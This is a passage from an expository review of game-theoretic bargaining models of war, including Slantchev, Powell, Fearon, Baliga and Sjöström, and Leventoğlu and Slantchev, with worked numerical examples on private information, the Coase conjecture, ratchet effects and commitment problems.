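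How close the two sides' estimates must be before the war ends depends on the losses from another round of fighting and what the uninformed side could gain from it. The claim that real wars end when beliefs converge would be untestable if the only evidence of convergence were that the war had stopped. In the model, the required closeness can be calculated, as Slantchev does in a later example.

### Who gains from the uncertainty?

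Slantchev also claims that behaviour in negotiations reveals more than battles do, because a refusal can rule out a type of opponent completely. This claim has shaped how people use the model. He suggests that it explains why governments at war often avoid talks until there is an armistice. He admits that some of the effect comes from the model's rule that each side must state a counteroffer whenever it refuses, whereas real governments can stay silent.

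Slantchev also argues that uncertainty about an opponent's strength helps the opponent if it is weak and hurts it if it is strong. A weak opponent gets a better offer than it would if its weakness were known, because the uninformed side has to offer enough that the weak opponent prefers accepting to imitating a stronger one. A strong opponent has to suffer losses in battle to prove its strength. Slantchev therefore expects powerful states to favour openness about military strength and weaker ones to oppose it.

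In the two-battle example above, the attacker's uncertainty about the defender's strength helps a weak defender without hurting a strong one. A strong defender can expect 0.62 by refusing and fighting. It would get the same 0.62 if the attacker knew it was strong, because the attacker makes every offer and never has to give more than the defender expects from fighting. Uncertainty can hurt a strong side only if that side could otherwise have used its own offers to get more than this minimum.

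### The 2006 correction

Three years after the article appeared, Slantchev published a correction. Yoji Sekiya had alerted him to a mistake in the proof of Proposition 2. In the proof, the uninformed side still thinks its opponent might be strong after receiving an acceptable demand. But under the proposition's strategies, only a moderate opponent makes such a demand, so the uninformed side should conclude that its opponent is moderate.

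The mistake matters because it made honesty look too attractive. In Slantchev's corrected example, when the uninformed side believes there is a 0.10 chance that its opponent is strong, it puts its own chance of winning the next battle at 0.69. If it learns that its opponent is moderate, that estimate rises to 0.75, and it will insist on better terms. A moderate opponent may therefore do better by making the same unreasonable demand as a strong one.

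As in the last section, the example has ten forts, and the uninformed side wins a battle with probability 0.75 against a moderate opponent and 0.15 against a strong one. The prize is worth 1 in each period. While the war continues, the uninformed side gets 0.10 per period and its opponent gets 0.05. Slantchev does not state the discount factor, but his figures fit a value of about 0.9.

Suppose the uninformed side holds six forts and it is its turn to make an offer. These are its choices, with Slantchev's values.

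| Offer | Share the uninformed side would keep | Who accepts | Average value to the uninformed side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle at once | 0.32 | Moderate and strong | 0.32 |
| Screen | 0.35 | Moderate only | 0.34 |

If its opponent is moderate, the uninformed side gets 0.35 from the screening offer, compared with 0.32 from settling right away. If its opponent is strong, it has to fight a battle before settling, so it loses 0.085 and gets about 0.235. That loss is a tenth of the 0.85 that the two sides together lose in a period of war, because with a discount factor of 0.9 one period counts for a tenth of the total. The uninformed side is 90 percent sure that its opponent is moderate, so screening gives it an average of 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.235, or about 0.34, which is slightly better than settling.

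Screening stops being worthwhile once the uninformed side puts the probability that its opponent is strong above 0.30. It then offers terms that both types accept, and the fighting ends even though it still does not know which type it faces. Convergence in this example means only that the estimate has passed 0.30, so the uninformed side can misjudge its opponent. If its estimate starts at 0.40 and the opponent is moderate, it concedes the terms due to a strong opponent without a battle.

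### When every type makes the same demand

Now suppose it is the informed side's turn to make an offer, and the uninformed side holds the same six forts. A moderate opponent can make an acceptable demand, which reveals its type and gets it 0.26. Or it can demand the whole prize, fight a battle, and then accept the next screening offer. It will probably lose the battle, but this option is still worth 0.56 on average. A strong opponent also prefers to make an unacceptable demand, so the uninformed side can't tell from the demand which type it faces.

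Only the battle then changes the uninformed side's belief, from 0.10 to 0.02 after a victory or 0.27 after a defeat. Neither change affects its decision to keep screening, because both figures are below the level at which it would stop. It offers terms that leave it with 0.40 after a victory and 0.34 after a defeat, but the terms differ only because it now holds seven forts or five. If its starting belief were 0.15 instead, a defeat would raise the belief to about 0.38, and the uninformed side would stop screening and offer terms acceptable to a strong opponent.

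Patience has the opposite effect on signalling from the one in the original proposition. Slantchev finds that very impatient types all make the same acceptable demand, and the war ends. Moderately patient types may separate, with the weaker type making an acceptable demand and the stronger an unacceptable one. Very patient types all make unacceptable demands, because a weaker type loses little by waiting and gains a lot from being mistaken for a stronger one. For some values of the other quantities in the model, no level of patience makes the types separate.

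The pooling result depends on what the uninformed side would conclude if the opponent made an acceptable demand, which should never happen. Slantchev assumes it would conclude that the opponent is moderate. If it instead kept its earlier belief, a moderate opponent could get good terms at once by making such a demand, and pooling would break down. His assumption is reasonable, since a strong opponent would rather wait, but the mathematics does not require it.

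With three types of opponent, the corrected model produces a slightly longer war than the original. In Slantchev's example, a weak opponent accepts the first offer. A moderate one refuses it, makes an unacceptable demand, and accepts the uninformed side's next offer, after two battles. A strong one refuses that offer too and settles after three battles. In the original model, the moderate type settled after one battle and the strong type after two.

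### What remains of the original claims

Slantchev maintains that the 2003 article's substantive conclusions all survive, and the correction supports each of them. Fighting and bargaining both reveal information, the uninformed side screens out weaker types first, patient sides take longer to settle, and the sides can settle once their beliefs are close enough, even if some uncertainty remains. He also accepts that the strong type can still signal by its demands, as in the original Proposition 2, but that this behaviour is harder to obtain than pooling.

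His claim that bargaining reveals more than battles holds for answers to the uninformed side's offers, but not for the demands of a patient opponent, which reveal nothing. He does not make this distinction. In the corrected example, a refusal of the screening offer raises the probability that the opponent is strong from 0.10 to 1, while a defeat in battle raises it only to 0.27. An opponent's refusals are therefore better evidence of its strength than its demands.

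In the corrected example, weaker types gain a lot from uncertainty. When the uninformed side makes the first offer from six forts, a moderate opponent gets 0.65. Calculating from Slantchev's figures, that opponent would get only 0.24 if the uninformed side knew its type. The opponent's chance of winning a fight to the finish from that position is about 1 in 700, so hardly any of the 0.65 reflects its own prospects in the war. Most of it comes from the uninformed side's belief that there is a one in ten chance the opponent is strong.

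Uncertainty about its type hurts a strong opponent only when it is the opponent's turn to make an offer. If the uninformed side knew the opponent was strong, the opponent could demand 0.71 and get it. Because the uninformed side doesn't know, the opponent has to make a demand that will be rejected and keep fighting, which is worth about 0.63 to it on the same figures. When the uninformed side makes the first offer, a strong opponent can expect 0.68 whether or not its type is known. A strong opponent therefore loses much less than a weak one gains, and most of the weak opponent's gain comes from the uninformed side's share.

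## If offers can be made quickly, is a battle still needed?

In the simplest versions of these models, a refusal leads to fighting before anyone can make another offer. Real governments can send a better offer within hours, long before the next battle. If they could learn enough from a few days of intense bargaining, neither side would need to fight. How much they can learn this way depends largely on whether the secret is resolve or capability.

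### The Coase conjecture

In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase considered a monopolist selling a durable good. The monopolist would like to charge eager buyers a high price and then cut the price for everyone else. But eager buyers expect the cut, so they wait. If the seller can change its price very often, they lose almost nothing by waiting, and the seller has to charge close to its lowest price from the start. This prediction is called the Coase conjecture. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson later confirmed it for a standard model of a buyer and a seller.

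In a war, a side that doesn't know its opponent's strength wants to make peace while conceding as little as possible. If it could commit to a hard line, it would make a low offer and threaten a long fight before any better one, and a weak opponent would accept. But then only a strong opponent would refuse, so after a refusal the uninformed side would want to immediately offer terms a strong opponent would accept, instead of carrying out its threat. A weak opponent can foresee this, so it refuses too. When offers follow one another quickly, the uninformed side therefore has to offer almost everything the strongest possible opponent would demand, almost at once.

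The argument holds only if there is always time for another offer. If both sides knew that one offer was the last before fighting, the uninformed side could use that offer to screen, as in the single-offer example at the start. Economists who study strikes have a similar problem, because the Coase conjecture implies that strikes should be shorter than they are. Fearon and Jin note that some models produce strikes of realistic length by adding a deadline, or by assuming that one side can refuse to make or hear offers for a set time.

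By one count, the median war between states since the Second World War has lasted 3.4 months and the median civil war eight years. If the Coase conjecture applied to wars, private information could not explain why they last this long.

### Hidden resolve and hidden capability

Powell tested this by fixing the time between battles and increasing the number of offers that can be made in that time. Both sides pay the cost of preparing and deploying their forces while they talk. If the informed side's secret is its cost of fighting, fast offers settle the dispute before any battle (Proposition 3). If the secret is its strength, either the first offer satisfies the strongest possible type or there is some chance of a battle (Proposition 4).

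The first section's examples, in which the tougher type holds out for 0.7 and the other for 0.3, show why the results differ. With hidden resolve, war is worth only 0.1 to the uninformed side against either type. If that side can't tell the types apart with a low offer, it does better to concede 0.7 and keep 0.3, even if it thinks the tougher type is unlikely.

When capability is hidden, war is worth 0.1 to the uninformed side against a strong opponent and 0.5 against a weak one. If that side believes there is a one in four chance that its opponent is strong, war is worth 0.4 on average. Conceding 0.7, which a strong opponent would accept, would leave it only 0.3, so it would rather fight. It concedes at once only if it thinks its opponent is at least as likely to be strong as weak.

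In both cases, fast offers stop the uninformed side from learning its opponent's type before a battle, but this can hinder peace only when capability is hidden.

### Could a peaceful ordeal replace a battle?

If the types differ only in how well they would fight, a strong opponent and a weak one lose the same amount by waiting while the two sides talk. Suppose the informed side can have 0.50 now or 0.65 later, as in the example of rising offers, but can get the better offer by waiting, without fighting. If waiting reduces the payoff by 0.02, both types would get 0.63 by waiting, so both refuse 0.50. If it reduces the payoff by 0.20, both would get only 0.45, so both accept 0.50. In either case, the uninformed side learns nothing about its opponent's capability from whether the opponent waits.

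A battle can separate the types because a weak opponent is more likely to collapse in it. A peaceful ordeal could also separate them if a weak opponent lost more by going through it than a strong one did. Waiting raises the offer from 0.50 to 0.65, so the weak opponent would have to lose more than 0.15 and the strong one less. For example, if the weak lost 0.20 and the strong lost 0.05, a weak opponent would accept 0.50 and a strong one would go through the ordeal to get 0.65. A long mobilisation might meet this condition if a strong side could sustain it easily and a weak side could not. It wouldn't if the losses depended only on wealth or patience and these had little to do with strength in battle.

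The ordeal also has to be hard to skip. Once a strong opponent has shown its strength by refusing 0.50, both sides would gain by settling on 0.65 without the ordeal. But a weak opponent that expected this settlement would refuse 0.50 too. In Powell's model, the sides can't cut a battle short once it has begun, which gives the uninformed side some of the commitment it otherwise lacks.

### Long wars without fixed battles

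Proposition 4 could therefore result from the assumption that battles have a fixed length. If fighting could stop at any moment, "some chance of a battle" might mean only a brief skirmish. In an unpublished 2013 paper, Fearon dropped the fixed length and argued that the Coase conjecture would then hold for hidden capability too, if both sides could be sure that a settlement would last. In *Long Wars*, Baliga and Sjöström (2023) study the same case and reach the opposite conclusion. Fearon and Jin also say that the 2013 paper did not analyse this case correctly.

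In *Long Wars*, the uninformed side makes offers at regular intervals, and fighting continues between offers. Either side may collapse at any time, and a weak opponent is more likely to collapse than a strong one. The question is what happens as the interval between offers shrinks to zero.

The numbers in this example are invented. The uninformed side collapses at an annual rate of 0.1, or once in ten years of fighting on average. A strong opponent collapses at the same rate, and a weak one at 0.5. The prize yields 1 a year in peace, but during the war each side gets 0.4 a year, so fighting wastes a fifth of the yield. Future income is discounted at 5 percent a year, and the uninformed side thinks its opponent is equally likely to be strong or weak.

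With no negotiations, the value of fighting until someone collapses, expressed as a permanent share of the prize, is

(rπ + a) / (a + b + r),

where r is the discount rate, π is a side's wartime income, a is the rate at which the other side collapses and b is the rate at which it collapses itself. For a strong opponent this is (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.1) / 0.25, or 0.48.

| Type of the informed side | Value of a fight to the finish to the informed side | Value to the uninformed side |
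|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Weak | 0.18 | 0.80 |

A strong opponent will accept no less than 0.48, so an offer that both types accept leaves the uninformed side with at most 0.52. Fighting to the end gives that side 0.64 on average, so it would rather do that than make such an offer at the start. Baliga and Sjöström call this the lemons condition, after the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones, or lemons, may not offer enough to interest the owner of a good car. In the example, the condition holds whenever the uninformed side thinks the chance of a weak opponent is above 12.5 percent.

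The lemons condition rules out an immediate settlement with a strong opponent. To show that the war must also last some time, *Long Wars* calculates the most a weak opponent can get. The payoffs can't add up to more than the whole prize. The uninformed side can secure 0.64 by offering nothing, and a strong opponent can secure 0.48 by refusing everything. The two types are equally likely, so a weak opponent can get at most (1 − 0.64 − 0.5 × 0.48) / 0.5, or 0.24.

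But a weak opponent can feign strength by refusing every offer below 0.48 and hoping that a better one comes before it collapses. If the uninformed side were likely to offer 0.48 soon, feigning strength would be worth nearly 0.48 to a weak opponent, far above the 0.24 limit. An offer of 0.48 must therefore come late or have only a small chance of coming early. On these numbers, the chance that the uninformed side offers a strong opponent acceptable terms within a year, provided neither side has collapsed, is at most 36 percent. The chance that neither side collapses in a year of fighting with a strong opponent is 82 percent. A strong opponent therefore has at least a 0.64 × 0.82 chance, or about 52 percent, of fighting for at least a year.

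The same calculation gives a probability of at least 0.67 for six months and at least 0.21 for two years. The lower bound falls to zero at about 2.6 years. These bounds don't depend on how quickly offers are made. They hold in every Nash equilibrium of the model, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing only its own. So, unlike the pooling result in Slantchev's correction, they don't require an assumption about what the uninformed side would conclude from an unexpected move.

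The guaranteed period of fighting is much shorter when fighting wastes more. If each side got only 0.1 a year during the war, the lemons condition would still hold, but fighting would be guaranteed for only about three months. This model most easily explains long wars when fighting wastes little compared with the future value of the prize. The lemons condition always holds if the discount rate is low enough, which fits Slantchev's finding that patience prolongs wars.

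The published version of *Long Wars* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2026) keeps the conclusion that the uninformed side concedes a large share only after the war has lasted long enough, and adds a lower limit on the war's expected length.

### How long could such a war last?

The 2023 version also constructs an equilibrium in which the uninformed side delays making a serious offer. This side initially believes there is a 50 percent chance that its opponent is weak, and it waits until the opponent's survival has lowered that to 12.5 percent, which takes about 4.9 years in the example. A war with a strong opponent has a 38 percent chance of lasting that long without either side collapsing, compared with 5 percent for a war with a weak one. After the wait, the uninformed side makes an offer that a weak opponent is barely willing to accept, and almost immediately afterward offers 0.48.

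In this equilibrium, outside help for the informed side can prolong the war. Suppose a third party wants to support that side but doesn't know its type, and gives it training that lowers a weak side's rate of collapse from 0.5 to 0.3. War against a weak opponent becomes less attractive, but telling the types apart takes longer, and the wait for a good offer grows from 4.9 to about 7.8 years. If the training lowered the rate to 0.14, the two types would be so similar that the uninformed side would settle at once. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that support meant to help a weak side should be overwhelming. They add that sanctions on the uninformed side can also prolong the war. Sanctions make that side more likely to collapse, but they also raise the share that a strong opponent demands.

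These longer waits are less certain than the 2.6-year guarantee. In the constructed equilibrium, the uninformed side makes no early offer because it would immediately conclude from a refusal that its opponent was strong. Fearon and Jin exclude equilibria that depend on such sudden changes of belief. In the equilibrium that remains, offers rise gradually, and a weak opponent accepts each with some probability. With the numbers in the example, their formula gives a maximum war length of about 4.5 years, so excluding those beliefs makes little difference to how long the war can last.

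It does make war possible in more cases. By their formula, fighting can occur once the uninformed side thinks its opponent has more than about a 5 percent chance of being weak, rather than 12.5 percent. Between those two figures, a mediator who could hold both sides to a plan could prevent war. Without one, the uninformed side is tempted to try a lower offer first. Above 12.5 percent, even that mediator would have to let a strong opponent fight for a while.

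### How far war resembles buying a used car

Bargaining over capability is like haggling over a used car because one side's secret affects what the deal is worth to the other. In the *Long Wars* example, war against a weak opponent is worth 0.80 to the uninformed side. If the uninformed side offers between 0.20 and 0.48 and the opponent accepts, it learns that the opponent was weak and that fighting would have been better. It has to make some offers in this range anyway, because it can settle with a strong opponent only by raising its offer to 0.48. The model assumes that the uninformed side honors a bargain even if it regrets it.

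According to Fearon and Jin, this regret slows the bargaining. If a weak opponent were likely to accept one of these offers, the uninformed side would be better off not making it. In equilibrium, a weak opponent therefore almost always refuses, and the uninformed side learns very little from each refusal. With hidden resolve there is no such range, so the uninformed side gains by speeding up the deal, and the Coase conjecture holds.

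They illustrate the difference with a government that makes offers to a rebel group. The prize is worth 1 a year, the discount rate is 5 percent, and there is a three in four chance that the rebels are weak. In every row the government doesn't know the rebels' cost of fighting, and in some rows it doesn't know their capability either. The durations are for cases in which war breaks out.

| What else the rebels hide | Offers per year | Average length of war | Longest possible war |
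|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 2 months | 3 months |
| Nothing | 365 | 2 to 3 days | 3 days |
| Whether they would win 51 or 49 percent of fights to the finish | 12 | 4 months | 9 months |
| Whether they would win 51 or 49 percent of fights to the finish | 365 | 3 months | 7 months |
| Whether the government can defeat them | 12 | 15 months | 35 months |
| Whether the government can defeat them | 52 | 12 months | 33 months |

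When only costs are hidden, more frequent offers shorten the war proportionally. If capability is even slightly hidden, making an offer every day instead of every month shortens the average war by only about a quarter. In the last two rows, strong rebels can never be defeated, and weak ones would last a year on average. Fearon and Jin think the model is too simple to fit to real wars, but they find it notable that it produces wars of realistic length at all.

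In war, unlike in a car sale, one side can also take the prize by force, and the secret concerns the value of continuing to fight rather than the value of the thing in dispute. Fighting can therefore reveal the secret directly. Their comparison is to a buyer and seller who haggle over the car while driving it across the country.

Whether fighting is informative affects both the chance of war and its length. In the third and fourth rows of the table, both types of rebels are equally likely to survive a month of fighting, so the government learns only from refusals, as a car buyer would. When weak rebels are more likely to collapse, survival is evidence of strength, and with very fast offers the longest possible war is at most half as long as in an otherwise similar case where survival is uninformative. Weak rebels also find it harder to imitate strong ones, because they may not last long enough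 to receive the better offer. But informative fighting makes a war more likely to begin, since weak rebels refuse the first few offers more often. A settlement is most likely at the start, or near the end of a long period in which hardly any offer succeeds.

### When both sides can wait

In the results so far, only one side has private information, and only the other side makes offers. Langlois and Langlois (2012), in *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?*, drop both assumptions. In their model, each side is unsure of the other's type, and both can make or accept offers at any moment during the war. For most of the war, each side holds to an extreme position and hopes the other will give in. They learn about each other over time, but they don't use what they learn to narrow their differences.

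This objection applies to models with very frequent offers as well as slow ones. Even if turns last only a second, a side that refuses an offer has to wait for its next turn, and it loses something by waiting. If a side can choose when to speak, it can accept a standing offer a moment later and lose almost nothing, so it has less reason to accept now. Langlois and Langlois argue that the rapid agreement in other models comes partly from their fixed turns.

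The objection doesn't show that battles fail to reveal capability, because capability isn't secret in the model behind it. The model describes the fighting with Lanchester's equations, which relate each side's losses to the forces it faces and leave nothing to chance. Uncertainty about capability would require random results in battle. The model's result is more of a challenge to the idea that fast offers settle disputes over resolve. Under Powell's Proposition 3, fast offers do settle them when only one side has a secret. If both sides have one, each may gain by appearing more determined than it is, and the chance to talk at any time may not help.

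It is also unclear how general Langlois and Langlois's result is. They look for equilibria in which different types behave differently, and set aside those in which all types behave alike and neither side learns anything. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) shows that a simpler model, in which each side waits for the other to quit, generally has a continuous range of equilibria when both sides have secrets. In some cases these equilibria differ in how aggressive one side is compared with the other, so the sides' costs and beliefs don't determine which will hold out longer. Standing firm can be rational when both sides have secrets about their resolve, but how long each side does so may depend on what it expects of the other.

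## When does fighting reveal strength without bringing a settlement?

Most of the models so far assume that a settlement holds once both sides agree to it. In practice, no court can enforce a bargain between enemies, and a side that accepts terms today may face a harsher demand next month. So a weak side has a new reason to refuse offers, and two sides can fight even when they agree completely about their relative strength.

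### The ratchet effect

In many wars, months or years pass without either side making a serious offer. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, suggests this is because accepting an offer can be dangerous. A side that accepts modest terms shows that it is weak, and its opponent can then cut the terms to the least a weak side would take. Economists call this the ratchet effect and found it in rental contracts, where a customer who agrees to a high price can expect to keep paying it.

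In Fearon's model, the two sides divide a prize worth 1 in every round. The uninformed side, a government, offers its opponent a share for that round only. If the opponent refuses, they fight during that round and the opponent gets a payoff of w. A strong opponent always survives a round of fighting, while a weak one survives with probability β. If the opponent collapses, the uninformed side keeps the whole prize from then on. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now. Once the uninformed side knows whether its opponent is strong or weak, it offers the least that opponent would accept, which is w for a strong opponent and w(1 − δ)/(1 − βδ) for a weak one.

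Suppose the uninformed side wants to make an offer that only a weak opponent will accept. The offer has to make up for the poor terms that will follow. By refusing, a weak opponent could fight for one round and, if it survived, get w in every later round by passing as strong. To be worth accepting, the offer must therefore be at least

w[1 + βδ/(1 − δ) − δ/(1 − βδ)].

But if the offer is larger than w, a strong opponent will take it too and go back to war in the next round. Fearon shows that no offer meets both requirements when δ is greater than 1/(1 + β).

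If β and δ are both 0.9, this condition holds easily, since 1/(1 + β) is about 0.53. A weak opponent would need an offer of about 4.4 times w, while a strong one refuses only offers up to w. If w is 0.4, the weak opponent would need about 1.75 in a single round, more than the whole prize.

### Fighting until one offer suits both types

Since no offer can separate the types, the uninformed side can either offer w to both or keep fighting. Suppose it gets 0.5 in each round of war and its opponent gets 0.4, so that fighting wastes 0.1. By Fearon's formula, it offers 0.4 only when it thinks its opponent has at most a 28 percent chance of being weak. If its estimate starts at 50 percent, its opponent has to survive ten rounds to bring it below 28 percent. Nobody makes a serious offer during those rounds. A strong opponent always lasts that long, and a weak one has a 35 percent chance of doing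 so. The peace that follows is stable because both types accept it, so accepting is no longer a sign of weakness.

Making offers more often doesn't shorten this war. It lets the uninformed side go back on a deal sooner, which makes accepting even less attractive to a weak opponent. As the time between offers shrinks to zero, the uninformed side settles once the chance that its opponent is weak has fallen to

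z = rcT/w,

where r is the annual discount rate, c is the amount that fighting wastes each year, and T is the average number of years it would take to defeat a weak opponent. If the two types were equally likely at the start, the war can last at most T × ln((1 − z)/z) years. The table applies these formulas to invented numbers: a discount rate of 5 percent, a waste of 0.1 a year and a wartime payoff of 0.4 a year.

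| Average time needed to defeat a weak opponent | Chance of weakness at which the uninformed side settles | Longest possible war |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 percent | 4.4 years |
| 5 years | 6 percent | 13.5 years |
| 20 years | 25 percent | 22 years |
| 30 years | 38 percent | 15 years |
| 40 years | 50 percent | No war |

The longest wars occur when a weak opponent would be hard to defeat, but not so hard that trying is pointless. If a weak opponent would collapse quickly, the side unsure of its opponent's strength soon learns that an opponent still fighting is strong. If a weak opponent would take decades to defeat, the uninformed side does better to settle at the start.

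Fearon's result depends on a weak opponent losing its bargaining power once its weakness is known. If a opponent known to be weak could still expect more than w in each round, some offer would always separate the types. If both sides expected the same terms whatever the opponent's type, the uninformed side would have no reason to learn the type. Fearon notes that an opponent certain to collapse in the first round would accept a very small offer immediately. He guesses that with many types, a few early settlements might come before the long period without serious offers.

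Baliga and Sjöström showed that a long war over hidden capability can happen without the ratchet effect, but the effect gives the two sides another reason to go so long without serious talks.

### When the secret is what the opponent wants

Battles reveal much less about an opponent's aims than about its capability. Suppose an opponent could be one of two types with identical armies. One type wants to conquer the uninformed side completely. The other wants better terms and would find a conquered country expensive to govern. Both types are equally likely to win any battle, so the fighting does not change the uninformed side's belief about which type it faces.

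Refusals also reveal little, because another round of fighting lowers both types' payoffs by the same amount, 0.02. As before, the opponent can have 0.50 now or 0.65 after that round. Suppose now that only the uninformed side can collapse, with a 0.05 chance in each round, and that total victory is worth 1 to the would-be conqueror and 0.6 to the other type. Waiting is then worth about 0.65 to the would-be conqueror and 0.63 to the other type, so both refuse 0.50. Only an offer in the narrow gap between those two values would tell them apart. The gap was much wider in the earlier version, where the types differed in how likely they were to collapse.

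Even after learning its opponent's aims, a state may find no settlement acceptable. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that models based on private information alone cannot represent this. In those models, a state that knew everything about its opponent would always rather appease it than fight, however large the concession, because the state would keep what war would have destroyed.

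Powell's main example is Britain in the 1930s. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the senior official at the British Foreign Office thought this might be the first step in an eastward expansion, but did not want to rush to that conclusion. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying Hitler. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, British leaders became more confident that they understood his aims and less willing to accommodate them. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

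Germany was also unsure about Britain, so Powell accepts that the explanation based on secrets may account for when the war began. Hitler ordered an attack on Poland for 26 August 1939, then cancelled it within four hours after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. On 31 August he still expected Britain and France not to strike. But Powell points out that Hitler attacked Britain in the summer of 1940 because it was standing firm, not because he doubted that it would. Powell says that whether the two countries would have fought with full information is a judgement about something that never happened.

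### When both sides know that power will shift

A commitment problem can also rule out every settlement, even if neither side has any secrets.

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, the war costs each side 0.1 once, and the winner takes the prize from then on. If A attacks now, it wins with probability 0.6, so attacking is worth 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 to A. Both sides know that A's chance of winning will fall to 0.1 in the second period. A war would then be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to A, so B will offer it nothing. Since A can get at most 1 in the first period, waiting is worth at most 1 in total, so A attacks.

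Both sides would prefer a deal that gave A the whole prize in the first period and 0.2 in the second. A would get 1.2 and B 0.8, compared with 1.1 and 0.7 from war. But A knows that B would have no reason to hand over the 0.2 in the second period.

With these numbers, A attacks whenever its chance of winning will fall below 0.2. The threshold depends on B making the offer in the second period. If A made that offer, A could demand a larger share and would not gain by attacking now.

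Powell studies a longer contest, in which the prize pays out in every round without end and war destroys a fraction d of it. The declining side's chance of winning falls once, by an amount Δ. If the sides care enough about the future, the declining side attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

A fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough if war destroys a tenth of the prize, but the fall has to be about 43 points if war destroys three tenths. War still happens even though the declining side makes all the offers in this version, because whatever that side gains before the shift is small compared with the value of an endless future.

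Powell shows that the same logic covers seemingly different cases. In some disputes, the prize is itself a source of military strength, as the Golan Heights were in the 1967 war, so conceding it makes the opponent stronger. An advantage to striking first can create the same problem. Suppose each side would win with probability 0.6 if it struck first, and war destroys a tenth of the prize. Each side then values striking first at 0.54. No division gives both sides that much, so at least one prefers to attack. A side that holds back lets its opponent strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

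Powell also describes a case where power doesn't shift but peace is expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the United States would have to pay indefinitely for forces able to deter the Soviet Union, and he considered whether this might oblige the country to start a war at the best moment. In Powell's model, if both sides are very patient, at least one prefers war when it would destroy less than they together spend on their armies each period.

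### When fighting reveals a coming shift

Better information about a coming shift can cause a war that would not otherwise have happened. In the two-period example, suppose that A's chance of winning is equally likely to fall to 0.5 or to 0.1, and that neither side will learn which until the second period. A would get 0.4 in the second period if its chance had fallen to 0.5, and nothing if it had fallen to 0.1. Waiting is therefore worth up to 1.2 on average, and A prefers it to attacking. Now suppose that a skirmish in the first period reveals which shift is coming. If A learns that its chance will fall to 0.1, waiting is worth at most 1 and A attacks. The skirmish therefore raises the probability of war from zero to one half.

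In *Information, Commitment, and War*, Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba (2011) analyse a bargaining model with both hidden information and shifting power. They find that resolving uncertainty through fighting can keep a war going. A settlement can become less likely the longer the war lasts, and a side's aims can grow as it becomes more confident that its opponent will one day be unacceptably strong. Models of hidden strength alone would predict the opposite. Wolford and colleagues conclude that learning should lead to peace only when power is not shifting.

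If a battle shows only that an opponent is strong now, the uninformed side has a reason to offer more. But if it shows that the opponent is improving quickly, the uninformed side may have a reason to attack before the opponent gets even stronger. The pace of AI progress therefore matters as well as its present level.

### How destruction can make peace possible

If a commitment problem causes a war, it is not obvious why the war should end in a settlement, since the sides still cannot bind themselves. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) counts 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 of which ended without total military victory. It argues that an explanation of war must also account for these settlements, and offers an explanation in which fighting reveals nothing.

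In their model, each side has a stock of resources, and the two also dispute a prize. They can agree on a division in each period, but either can then launch a surprise attack. A battle uses up some of both sides' resources and may cause one side to collapse. If it does, the winner takes everything that remains. If only one side attacks, only the other can collapse. Both sides know all of this from the start.

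Peace lasts only if each side expects a surprise attack to bring so much further fighting that it isn't worth launching. But both sides want to settle as soon as they can. If a settlement will be possible after the next battle, neither can credibly threaten to fight for longer than that, so each expects to lose little by attacking.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) worked through an example in an earlier draft of the article. Each side starts with 30 units of resources and they dispute a prize worth 12, so there are 72 units in all. Each battle uses up 1 unit of each side's resources and carries an 18 percent chance that one of them collapses. If neither collapses, they fight twelve battles and then make peace with 48 units left.

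The last two steps show why the two sides can't stop fighting sooner. After eleven battles there are 50 units left, so an equal division would give each side 25. But a surprise attack is worth about 28.3, because it has an 18 percent chance of winning everything, and if it fails the sides will settle in the next period. After twelve battles, each side's share is 24. A surprise attack is now worth slightly less than that, because a failed attack would lead to six more battles before peace became possible again. The threat of those battles is credible only because the sides could not settle before the six battles were over.

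The settlement leaves each side with 24 units, less than the 30 it started with, so either would have done better to give up the prize without a fight. This ending is also unlikely, because both sides have only about a 9 percent chance of surviving twelve battles. In most such wars, one of them would collapse first. The example shows that destruction can make an agreement enforceable, but at these odds it does not explain why settlements are so common.

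### Which obstacles can a test of strength remove?

A test of strength could stop the war in Fearon's ratchet model, even though it would not make agreements binding. If the uninformed side knew its opponent's type, it would immediately offer 0.4 a round to a strong opponent or about 0.21 to a weak one, and either would accept. In the ten-round example, this would raise the uninformed side's average payoff from about 0.63 a round to 0.69. A strong opponent would get 0.4 with or without the test. A weak one would get slightly less than the 0.23 it can expect by fighting and hoping to pass as strong, so it has a reason to avoid the test.

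Being tested can also create new dangers for a weak side. Fearon believes that Saddam Hussein feared weapons inspections for this reason. Satisfying the United States would have required giving inspectors so much access that the American government could have used it to undermine his regime, for instance by showing his enemies at home that he lacked the weapons they feared.

When power is shifting, by contrast, a test of present strength does not address the cause of the war. In the two-period example, A already knows its chances in both periods but has no guarantee that B will keep a promise once B is stronger. Fearon likewise argues that the remedy depends on the cause. If the two sides are fighting because of unfounded optimism, outsiders can help by giving them better military analysis. If the cause is the ratchet effect or a coming shift in power, outsiders may have to guarantee and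 enforce the settlement.

Baliga and Sjöström (2024) argue in *Causes of War* that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace if the sides have different information about the balance of power, and that enforcement problems further increase the risk of war. Two sides with both problems may therefore need reliable evidence of each other's strength as well as someone who can enforce their agreement.

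## Do real wars end when beliefs about strength converge?

Even where a settlement would hold, real enemies may not reach one by learning about each other's strength. If they do, fighting that reveals more should bring peace sooner, and a side should demand less after defeats and more after victories. Unexpected results should also matter most early in a war, when there is little other evidence. In Fey's main model, a first victory raises a side's estimate of its chances from 0.50 to 0.67, but a victory after ten wins and ten losses raises it only from 0.50 to 0.52.

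Political scientists have tested some of these predictions with records of battles, casualties and peace talks. The records seldom show what leaders believed, so most tests compare battlefield events with when the war ended.

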